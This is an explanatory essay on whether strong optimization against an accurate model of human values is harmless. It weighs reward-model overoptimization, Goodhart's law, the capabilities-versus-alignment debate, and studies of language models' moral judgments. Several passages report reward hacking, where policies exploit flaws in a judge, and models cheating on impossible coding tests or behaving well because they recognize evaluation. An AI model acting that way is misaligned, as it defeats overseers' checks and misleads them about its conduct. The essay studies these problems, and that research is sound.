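# Whether a sufficiently accurate model of human values makes strong optimization harmless

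## The question and the ideas needed to state it

A value model is a computer model that has learned to rate plans, outcomes or answers by how good people would judge them to be. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about what would happen if an AI searched very hard for whatever a very accurate value model rates highest. Some expect the AI to arrive at states that people would endorse, meaning states they would approve of if they understood them and had not been manipulated. Others expect the search to find whatever errors the model still has.

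Suppose an AI is choosing a new plan for a city. It generates a million candidates, which differ in where the housing, schools, clinics, parks and roads go. Its value model scores each one from 0 to 100, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest score. Let U be a plan's score and V its true value, meaning how good the plan is by human standards. Nobody can look up V, because it depends on how people's lives would go in the finished city. The error is U minus V, which is positive when the model overrates the plan.

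Suppose the winning plan scores 95 but is really worth 70, an error of +25. Suppose also that another of the million plans scores 88 but is worth 90. The city gives up 20 points of true value by building the winner, and this loss is the regret. Error doesn't always cause regret. A model that overrated every plan by exactly 5 points would cause none, because it would still rank the plans correctly.

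Zheng, Lin and colleagues built an AI system that lays out land use and roads for urban communities of a few square kilometers (*Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its value network predicts how good a plan is, and its two policy networks choose where things go. (A policy is the part of an AI system that chooses actions or answers.) A plan counts as good if residents can reach services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, there is enough green space, and the roads are efficient. The value network learned to predict a plan's score under a formula that the researchers wrote, so it reflects human values only as far as the formula does.

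*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to the imagined case. The system planned districts in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, and part of each plan's score came from a language model that played residents, developers and the government and rated how satisfied each would be. The system's plans outscored the existing layouts by 27 to 45 percent. Plans that assigned land uses at random also outscored the existing layouts in all three cities, though by smaller margins. Yong and colleagues suggest that the existing layouts are decades old and may not fit current goals. That may be right, but those neighborhoods may also have merits that the score leaves out. The reported results can't be used to tell, because they are all values of U.

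Most of what researchers know about learned value models comes from chatbots. The usual kind there is the reward model, which learns from human ratings or comparisons and is then used to train or steer another model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the standard method, in which people pick the better of two outputs and a language model learns to give scores that agree with their picks. Developers can then use the scores instead of human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Papers on reward models often use "proxy reward" for U and "true reward" or "gold reward" for V.

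### What makes a search strong

The simplest way to optimize against a value model is best-of-n selection. The AI draws n candidates from its policy, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimization, because the AI returns whatever it would have produced anyway. The city example is best-of-n with n equal to a million. The method needs no retraining, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to get better answers from a language model that has already been trained.

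In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the strength of a search by the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the search's result. This probability is expressed in bits, the number of times 1 must be halved to reach it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of landing on the second best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits because a random draw would do at least that well a quarter of the time. Finding the best of a thousand plans is worth about 10 bits, and finding the best of a million is worth about 20, so the second 10 bits take roughly a thousand times as much work as the first.

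The measure counts only ranks, so it ignores how much better one rank is than the next, and it needs a baseline to define a "random" draw. It also ranks by U, which matters here because twenty bits of selection on U may amount to nearly twenty bits of selection on V, or to two, or to none.

A million is also small compared with the number of possible plans in some real problems. Zheng and colleagues estimate that planning one moderate-sized community can easily involve 4,000 possible actions at each of 100 steps. That gives 4,000 to the power of 100 possible sequences, a number with about 360 digits. No computer could list them all, so strong optimization usually means using a cleverer method than checking every option.

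One option is for the AI to plan. It builds a plan piece by piece, estimates how promising each partial plan is, and puts its effort into the promising ones. Dropping a bad partial plan rules out every complete plan that could have been built from it, so the AI can effectively search far more plans than it scores. If a random draw would match the result once in 10^30 tries, the search was worth about 100 bits, however few plans the AI examined.

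Training goes further, because it changes the policy itself. In each round of reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs and receives scores for them, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Yong and colleagues' planner went through 5,000 rounds for each community. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts all the reward it can. After such training, the policy may produce a high-scoring plan on its first attempt with no visible search, because the search took place during training.

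There is no good common unit for all these methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, to record how far optimization moves a policy from where it began. For best-of-n the distance has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 6 for a thousand candidates and 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. For the million city plans it would be 12.8. But reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance than best-of-n for a similar improvement in score, and they concluded that the distance should not be used to compare methods. "Strong optimization" is best understood loosely, as choosing the highest-scoring option from a very large set, whether by listing, sampling, planning or training.

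### Goodhart's law

People ran into trouble with optimized measures long before reward models existed. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

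*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team whose players are chosen by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so height is a decent measure of ability as long as coaches don't select for it too strongly. But a coach who signed the dozen tallest people in the country would end up with several who can barely play, and would lose to a coach who held tryouts.

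The tall team would probably still beat a dozen people picked off the street, though. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify how much goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies at least four mechanisms behind it. The most basic is closely related to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

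### What "accurate" and "harmless" could mean

Knowing what humans value is different from pursuing it. A con artist can understand a victim's hopes and exploit them. The question here is only whether things would turn out well if an AI did pursue whatever its value model rates highest.

Everyone in the dispute can agree that optimizing a bad model of human values would be dangerous and that optimizing a perfect one would produce the best plan. They disagree about whether optimizing a *sufficiently accurate* model is *harmless*, and both terms are hard to define precisely.

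A model's accuracy has to be measured on some set of cases. Huang and colleagues grade a reward model by its average squared error on the answers that a language model ordinarily gives, which is a sensible measure. But the winning city plan is unusual because it scored highest out of a million, and it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A model with a low average error can still have a large worst-case error, so two people can both call a model accurate and expect different things from the plan it ranks highest.

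"Harmless" needs a comparison. The city could compare its new plan with the score the model gave it, with the best plan it could have had, or with an ordinary plan that it might have adopted without any search. Suppose ordinary plans score 50 and are worth 50. As before, the winner scores 95, and the best plan available is worth 90. By its score, the winner should bring a gain of 45 points. It might turn out in any of these ways:

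| Outcome | True value of the winning plan | Actual gain over an ordinary plan | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less gain than promised | 70 | +20 | 20 |
| No gain | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Harm | 20 | −30 | 70 |

The AI's own score is 95 in every row, so the AI cannot use it to tell these outcomes apart. Every row also has regret, so "the AI failed to find the best plan" is a much weaker criticism than "the AI made the city worse".

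Mathematical work on Goodhart's law makes similar distinctions, but papers define the terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. In one of their weak examples, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. As selection on U gets stricter, the average V of the selected options rises and then levels off, while U keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a "benign" version, in which U gradually stops being informative about V among the top-scoring options, but V still rises toward its maximum. They also reserve "strong" for cases where V falls to its lowest possible value, a much stricter condition than the earlier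 paper's.

The word "harm" is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose that searching a thousand plans gives the city a plan worth 75, and searching a million gives it one worth 65. The extra search did harm, but the city is still better off than with an ordinary plan worth 50, which is a much milder result than the bottom row of the table. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, would call this reward hacking, their term for true reward that rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. They prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, under certain mathematical conditions, true reward on average changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

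Which of these happens, and when, depends on the strength of the search as well as on the value model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions that have right and wrong answers, where the scores of each group follow a bell curve. Say that right answers score higher on average, by a gap g, but that the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with a standard deviation larger by s. Best-of-n then helps at first and later hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

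n = exp(g² / 2s²)

With g = 1, this happens at about 3,000 candidates if s = 0.25 and at about 270,000 if s = 0.2. The formula gives only a rough scale, so the ideal n may differ somewhat. If the scores of wrong answers are no more spread out than those of right answers, the wrong answers never catch up, and drawing more candidates keeps helping.

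## The argument that an AI's model of values will be as reliable as its model of the world

How a hard search turns out depends on the errors in the value model. Optimists expect a capable AI to make few of them, because it would learn what people value in the same way that it learns chemistry or traffic patterns. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human values are facts that the training data cover well, so a capable AI learns them.
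2. The value model stays accurate in unfamiliar cases, meaning cases unlike its training data.
3. A search for the highest score returns a case in which the model is accurate.
4. People would endorse the state that the search returns.

Premises 3 and 4 can fail separately. A model could rate all but one of a million city plans correctly, and premise 3 would still be false if the plan it misrated got the highest score. Premise 4 could be false even if a model predicted perfectly how people rate a description of a city, because people could still object to living there once they understood what it was like.

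Language models have made premise 1 much easier to believe. A reader of *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, said that these models probably learn from sources such as court rulings, thousands of philosophy books, and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions to them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 about any outcome and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as human judgment.

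Barnett directed this argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had long argued that aligning AI is hard. Yudkowsky, its co-founder, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would give a thumbs-up. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to prefer the things it predicts people would approve of.

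Both sides accept that an AI can learn to predict human ratings. But people can rate something highly without endorsing it, and Barnett's standard may be too low. One commenter pointed out that phoning a random stranger to ask what is good would meet that standard. Another objected that the stranger would be slower than the AI and would lack context. Both points are fair, but neither shows that an average person's judgment is good enough to pick the best of a million plans.

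### Millidge's five reasons

In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay that defends premise 2 as well as premise 1. It starts from a conjecture, made in a paper on chatbot training, that reward models usually generalize better than policies. Millidge gives five reasons to expect this to hold for human values in general.

Millidge argued that judging must be easy, in part because reward models can be small. Developers often make one by adding a single simple layer to a large language model, and they rarely put much effort into training it. But the layer is only the last step. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which training adjusts the whole language model along with the added layer. The design's success suggests that a large network already represents most of what it needs to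 judge an answer, which supports premise 1, but it doesn't suggest that a small network would be enough.

Evidence from practice counts against the idea that a small judge is enough. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy they train. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to pick the better of two stories, then used the judges' picks to train story-writing models. Among judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean judging is harder than writing.

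Millidge also argues that an AI can respond to uncertainty about values by assuming the worst. Of his five reasons, only this one bears directly on premise 3. This approach works only if the model's uncertainty is high in the cases where it is wrong.

Millidge also appealed to human experience, arguing that adults' problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and seldom from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. That is some evidence for premise 2, because adults do meet new situations. However, "not knowing what you want" sounds like a fault in a person's own value model. Most people also choose among a handful of options that nobody designed to fool them. People's judgment has done worse where companies have searched for things that appeal to them. Byrnes lists ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl as products that stimulate human drives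 more strongly than anything in the environment where those drives evolved. People are glad to have some of these and recognize others as disasters, so their judgment hasn't failed completely, but it hasn't reliably kept them from harm either.

The argument from childhood is weaker. Young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can do much about it. This suggests that a learner can pick up wants early, which fits premise 1. But a three-year-old's wants are a poor guide to what is good for the child, let alone for a city. The age at which children start to judge also doesn't indicate how accurate their judgments eventually become.

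### Whether judging is easier than producing

Millidge's remaining reason, and the most important, is that it is usually easier to recognize a good outcome than to bring it about, just as it is usually easier to check a proof than to find one. Barnett also gives this as a reason for optimism in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. Byrnes gives the example that someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one.

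The best experimental support comes from research on two ways to train chatbots using people's comparisons of answers. Developers can train a policy on the comparisons directly, or they can first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the policy against it. In theory, the direct method should work at least as well, because passing the data through a reward model can lose information and cannot add any. In practice, using a reward model gives better results. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent under idealized conditions, then tested possible explanations for the difference on models that write summaries. The best-supported explanation was that a fairly simple reward model is easier to learn from the comparisons than a good policy is. Training against the reward model then narrows the search to policies that some simple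 reward model would favor.

This supports premise 1, since it concerns how easily a judge can be learned. It is less clear that judges also generalize better. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and the same data. An explicit reward model computes a score with an added layer. An implicit reward model bases the score on how much training has raised the probability that the language model assigns to an answer. Implicit reward models often do worse on unfamiliar answers, and other researchers had suggested this is because they must learn to produce good answers as well as judge them.

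Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. They then trained an implicit and an explicit reward model on a classic hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model picked the correct route over an incorrect one in 99.3 percent of test pairs, and the explicit model did so in 98.0 percent, but the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

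That result supports Millidge's basic point, because a model learned to judge answers that it couldn't produce. But the ease of judging then doesn't explain why one kind of reward model generalizes better. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely more on the particular words in an answer, so they did worse than explicit models when the answers were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to math or code, they did as well as explicit models or better. *GRAM* (2025) similarly reports that reward models that score answers directly did better on familiar data, while those that generate their verdicts as text did better on unfamiliar data. A developer who picked the judge with the best score on familiar cases would have picked the wrong one for new cases. Premise 2 therefore can't be inferred from how easy judging is to learn, and needs its own evidence.

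The comparison with proofs has a more basic problem. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that mathematicians use, tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Barring bugs, it accepts only valid proofs, however strange they look and however hard someone searched for them. An AI can therefore generate a billion candidate proofs and rely on any that pass.

An exact checker would approve only good plans, but a learned judge gives no such guarantee. Suppose that only 100 of a million city plans are good, and that a judge recognizes all 100 but also approves one in every thousand bad plans. The judge is right about 99.9 percent of the plans, yet about 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 it approves are bad.

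Razin and colleagues define a "verifier" in a way that shows how demanding exactness is. For every problem, it must score every correct answer above every incorrect answer by at least a fixed margin. If r is the score, x the problem, y⁺ any correct answer and y⁻ any incorrect one, then

r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ

for some fixed δ greater than zero. A search cannot fool a judge that meets this condition, because no wrong answer ever outscores a right one. Getting 98 or 99 percent of test pairs right is impressive, but it isn't the same thing.

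The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement says what the mathematician meant. Nobody has written a formal statement of human values. Judging a plan also requires predicting what it will lead to. Most people can say at once whether they want a plague, but they might need years of study to notice that a plan for a new laboratory makes one more likely.

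Byrnes similarly writes that people have a source of "infinite perfect judgment in formal math, but not in moral philosophy". Byrnes also points out, however, that modern mathematics was built without proof checkers. Mathematicians relied on a fallible sense of which ideas were coherent, and that sense improved with practice. So fallible judgment can support a great deal of progress. But mathematicians had time to argue with one another and withdraw mistakes, and they weren't choosing the most convincing of a billion arguments and acting on it.

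### Millidge's concession

Millidge conceded that a reward model might have exploitable flaws. A policy could find them if it were much more capable than the reward model and developers trained it directly against that model without constraints. Millidge added that this capability gap is typical of current systems. The concession is large because premise 3 is about this kind of optimization.

The story-writing experiments suggest that the concession should be larger still. Raychev and colleagues had no human readers to rate the new stories, so they used a stand-in, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of the story pairs they held back for testing. They then trained a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Training raised its agreement with the stand-in on pairs of human-written stories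 from 60 to 83 percent.

A writer trained against the improved judge first rose to 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, then fell to 501. A writer trained for equally long against the original judge finished at 542, so the more accurate judge produced a better writer for a while but a slightly worse one in the end. The usual explanation for such a fall is that the writer exploits flaws in the judge. If that happened here, it happened even though the writer was the same size as the judge and the training method included a term that discourages a writer from drifting far from its starting point.

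Accuracy was also a poor guide in a second comparison. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced writers with higher peak ratings. A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore fail to predict what optimizing against it will produce. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Every rating comes from the stand-in, so the results don't establish which stories human readers would prefer.

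### Which generalizes further, capabilities or alignment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hold the opposite view to Millidge's. They expect an AI's ability to get things done (its capabilities) to generalize further than its tendency to aim at what people want (its alignment).

Yudkowsky argued in 2022, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that "reality hits back" when an AI has a false belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. He argued that no similar force corrects an AI whose goals match what people want in training but differ elsewhere. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training pull a system into. He says this leaves open what the system uses its reasoning for, and that there is "no analogous alignment well to slide into". Both writers draw on human evolution. Natural selection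 favored people who passed on their genes, but people invented condoms and didn't adopt passing on their genes as their goal even when they later understood this.

That example concerns motivation. People who use condoms know what natural selection favored but don't care. An AI might likewise understand human values without caring about them. Soares accepts that an AI might learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, and counts this as little evidence either way. In an error of knowledge, the AI pursues what it believes people would endorse, but its belief is wrong. If the AI is assumed to pursue whatever its value model rates highest, only errors of knowledge remain, so the condom example doesn't count against premises 1 and 2. Much of the dispute arises because Millidge was mostly writing about how well an AI can judge outcomes, while Soares was writing about what it will try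 to achieve.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument does apply to knowledge, though. If the city's AI underestimates traffic on a new road, jams will appear within a week, and the AI can correct its forecast without anyone's help. But if it overestimates how much residents will value a quiet, orderly district with nowhere to meet, somebody has to ask them before it can find the mistake, and residents who have never lived anywhere livelier may not know what they are missing. If the AI learns only from approval ratings, it may get better at predicting approval without getting better at predicting what residents would endorse if they understood the alternatives.

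Optimists are right that an AI can learn human values from the plentiful evidence in what people say, choose and regret, just as it learns from any other data. But most of this evidence is about ordinary life. Little of it covers states that nobody has experienced, which are the ones a strong search is likely to find.

Byrnes attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people work alongside an AI, they can form an opinion about each new option, and the AI can learn from those opinions. An AI that keeps making discoveries on its own will reach options and concepts that nobody had considered when it learned its values. Byrnes expects the second situation eventually and leans toward pessimism. If Byrnes is right, greater capability makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because a more capable AI creates more unfamiliar cases for its value model to evaluate.

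Even a value model as reliable as the rest of an AI's knowledge might not be reliable enough. An AI's beliefs about traffic also contain errors, and a search for the best road plan will tend to favor plans whose traffic the AI underestimates. A city can fix that mistake later by widening the road, but it can recover from an error about values only if people notice the error and can still reverse the decision.

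### How far trained conduct generalizes

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 addressed the related question of whether training an AI to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in others. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on stories about AI. They trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. They trained a second copy on similar documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then received the same training in math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

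On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, and training on good examples led to the highest scores. The effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. In chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on all but two evaluations, and on one of those two the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. On tests where the model carried out tasks over many steps as an agent, the three copies had similar average scores.

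*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result from rewarding good conduct itself. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average improvement of 9 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

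In another version, all the added conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers used the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

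Jagadeesh and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement. The model with the mixed set refused 24 percent of requests on the alignment evaluations, against 13 percent for the other model, but it also gave better answers when neither model refused. It might have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. It still did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, though the average gain shrank to under 4 points. The researchers also acknowledge that their evaluations may be more familiar to the model than they look, because many of them could depend on a shared trait such as honesty.

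The two studies are compatible, since reading about good conduct is different from being rewarded for it. Together they suggest that good conduct can spread well beyond the training situations, but doesn't do so automatically. Jagadeesh and colleagues found roughly what one would expect if a network learned honesty as a general idea, so their study gives premise 2 some support.

This evidence is indirect because behavior depends on motivation and habit as well as knowledge. The copies that read good examples and the copies that read bad ones may have understood human values equally well, however they behaved in the tests. A model can also behave honestly out of habit and still have mistaken ideas about what people would endorse.

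These evaluations are also easier than the task a value model would face. An AI can do well on them mostly by avoiding recognizable wrongs, such as inventing laboratory data or cheating on a programming task. To choose among a million city plans, it would have to rank many that contain no obvious wrong, including some unlike any existing city. Neither study had an AI search for whatever a value model rated highest. A more direct test of premise 2 is to give models unfamiliar moral cases and compare their judgments with those of people who have thought the cases through.

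## How well language models judge unfamiliar moral cases

Psychologists have run many tests of this kind since 2023, usually to find out whether a language model could replace human participants in their studies. They show people and models the same short descriptions of behavior and ask both to rate how moral or immoral each behavior is. If a model's ratings match people's on cases it has never seen, that supports premise 1 (a capable AI learns human values) and premise 2 (its value model stays accurate in unfamiliar cases).

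The human ratings only roughly approximate V, because online survey participants give their first reactions and might endorse different ratings after thinking about the cases.

An early result made language models look very good at this. In 2023 a team led by Danica Dillion compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of r = .95, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, recount. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.)

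However, a model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. Another team, led by Matthew Grizzard, compared how two OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

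Exaggeration alone would do little harm in a value model, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The models' coarse scoring was a more serious problem. For the 60 situations, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The models therefore gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently. If a thousand city plans tie for the top score, the AI cannot tell which is best.

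The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should spare. Larger models' choices mostly match the public's preferences, but the models pick the same option almost every time in cases where people are more evenly divided.

### What happens when the wording changes

The 464 scenarios came from published research, so they may have been in the models' training data. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to familiar wording rather than to meaning. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that each looked almost the same but meant something different. 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded versions on a scale from −4 to 4, and four models rated both.

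On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher. On the reworded ones, GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell from .99 to .53, and the other three models' correlations fell to between .46 and .64. One of those three, Centaur, was trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but it did no better than the ordinary model it was built from.

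Three of the items show what went wrong:

| Act, with the change in wording | People's average rating, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to *shame* him / to *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its *owner* / its *key* | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

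People rated all three acts very differently after the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. Over the whole set, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. An AI that used GPT-4o-mini to choose the best of these three reworded acts would have picked the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, which people rated lowest. The three are clear examples rather than typical ones, since people's ratings and GPT-4o-mini's were still positively correlated across all 30.

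*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) responded to this criticism. Dillion and two of the other researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. The team wrote a new version of each of 72 old scenarios, changing the meaning as well as the words, for example by making an act more harmful, its victim more vulnerable, or the harm unintended. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, supplied the human ratings for all 144 scenarios.

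Four models did well on the new cases. Their ratings correlated with people's at .89 to .95, compared with .97 to .98 on the old cases, and their errors were not significantly larger. Both this study and the earlier one tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so progress in AI can't be the main reason for the better result. Most of the difference probably comes from the scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues argued that many of the earlier rewordings made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." The people they surveyed found these rewordings more confusing than any other group of scenarios and disagreed more about how to rate them. If participants don't know what a sentence means, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

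The researchers then estimated how much of the models' difficulty this could explain. On the earlier study's items, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for disagreement reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

With only 30 pairs of items, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both no gap and one as large as the original. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove too much. People can disagree because a case is hard as well as because it is badly worded, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, and a value model needs to handle hard cases.

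Confusion also doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's answers very well. A rater who couldn't understand an item would presumably choose something near the middle of the scale, but GPT-4o-mini gave 3.74 out of a possible 4 to looking for the briefcase's key, and that item isn't hard to understand. The most likely interpretation is that models judge new cases well when someone describes them in ordinary language, but that at least the older models could fail badly when familiar wording suggested a different judgment than the meaning did.

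### Whose judgments the models have learned

The participants in both rewording studies lived in the United States. Dillion and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in each of 32 countries. The survey data came out after the models' training had ended. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the real averages at .60, and those of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, at .50. These correlations are far lower than those for moral scenarios, although the two tasks differ in more than geography.

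GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy and Hungary and least accurate for Japan, Greece and France, so its errors did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study that found a clearer divide, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures.

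Predicting individuals was harder still. When Llama received a person's age, sex, education, religion and other details, its predictions correlated with that person's answers at only .28. The evidence for Premise 1 is therefore strongest for the average American's reaction to a clearly described act. A value model for a city in Japan would need to capture what people there care about, and the evidence that language models can do this is weaker.

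### Whether a model can tell where it is wrong

Errors would matter less if a model could identify its unreliable ratings. Dillion and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to rate each of the 144 scenarios and report their confidence in each rating. The models also estimated how confusing people would find each scenario and how much people would disagree about it.

GPT-5 was very good at predicting people's confusion. Its estimates correlated with their reports at .81, compared with .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .31 for GPT-3.5. It was moderately good at predicting disagreement, and its estimates of the spread of answers correlated with the real spread at .53. It was also less confident about scenarios that people disagreed on.

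Yet GPT-5's confidence had almost no relation to how far its rating was from the human average (r = −.02). A useful confidence score would have a strongly negative correlation with error. The correlation was −.21 for GPT-3.5, whose confidence was therefore slightly useful, and +.20 for GPT-4o-mini, which tended to be more confident when it was more wrong. GPT-5's ratings were typically off by about a point on the scale from −4 to 4, so its errors were large enough for a confidence score to predict.

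GPT-5's confidence was more informative on a different task, estimating what share of people would choose each rating. Its estimates tended to be more accurate when it reported more confidence. The correlation between confidence and error was between −.33 and −.40, depending on the measure of error.

One explanation is that GPT-5's confidence mostly reflected how much people agree with one another, rather than how likely GPT-5 was to be wrong. Suppose nearly all residents would dislike a city plan, but the value model predicts that nearly all of them would love it. Because it predicts little disagreement, the model would assign high confidence to a badly mistaken score.

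Results from the three OpenAI models also suggest that some abilities improve faster than others. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the average squared error in rating the scenarios fell from 1.92 to 1.00, and predictions of human confusion became much better. The models' ability to flag their own errors did not improve similarly. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and confidence did predict error for some other models and tasks. For example, Llama's confidence correlated at −.22 with its error in predicting the family survey. Asking a model how sure it is may also be a poor way to measure its uncertainty.

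### Whether matching verdicts show matching values

Two judges can agree about every familiar case for different reasons, and those reasons can lead them to disagree about a new one. Suppose a city promised the residents of one street that it would never build on their park, but now plans to build on it and give them a larger park nearby. Someone who objects to broken promises only when they hurt people may see nothing wrong with the plan, while someone who thinks a promise matters in itself will object. They might have agreed on every earlier case if all the broken promises in those cases hurt someone.

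*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons as well as verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 moral test cases selected from a public collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict between 88 and 89 percent of the time. The people agreed with one another about 88 percent of the time.

In cases of everyday wrongdoing, people and models also chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The average overlap was .35 between a person and a model and .42 between two people. In cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, the figures were .24 and .27. By this measure, people agreed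 with models about reasons only slightly less than they agreed with each other.

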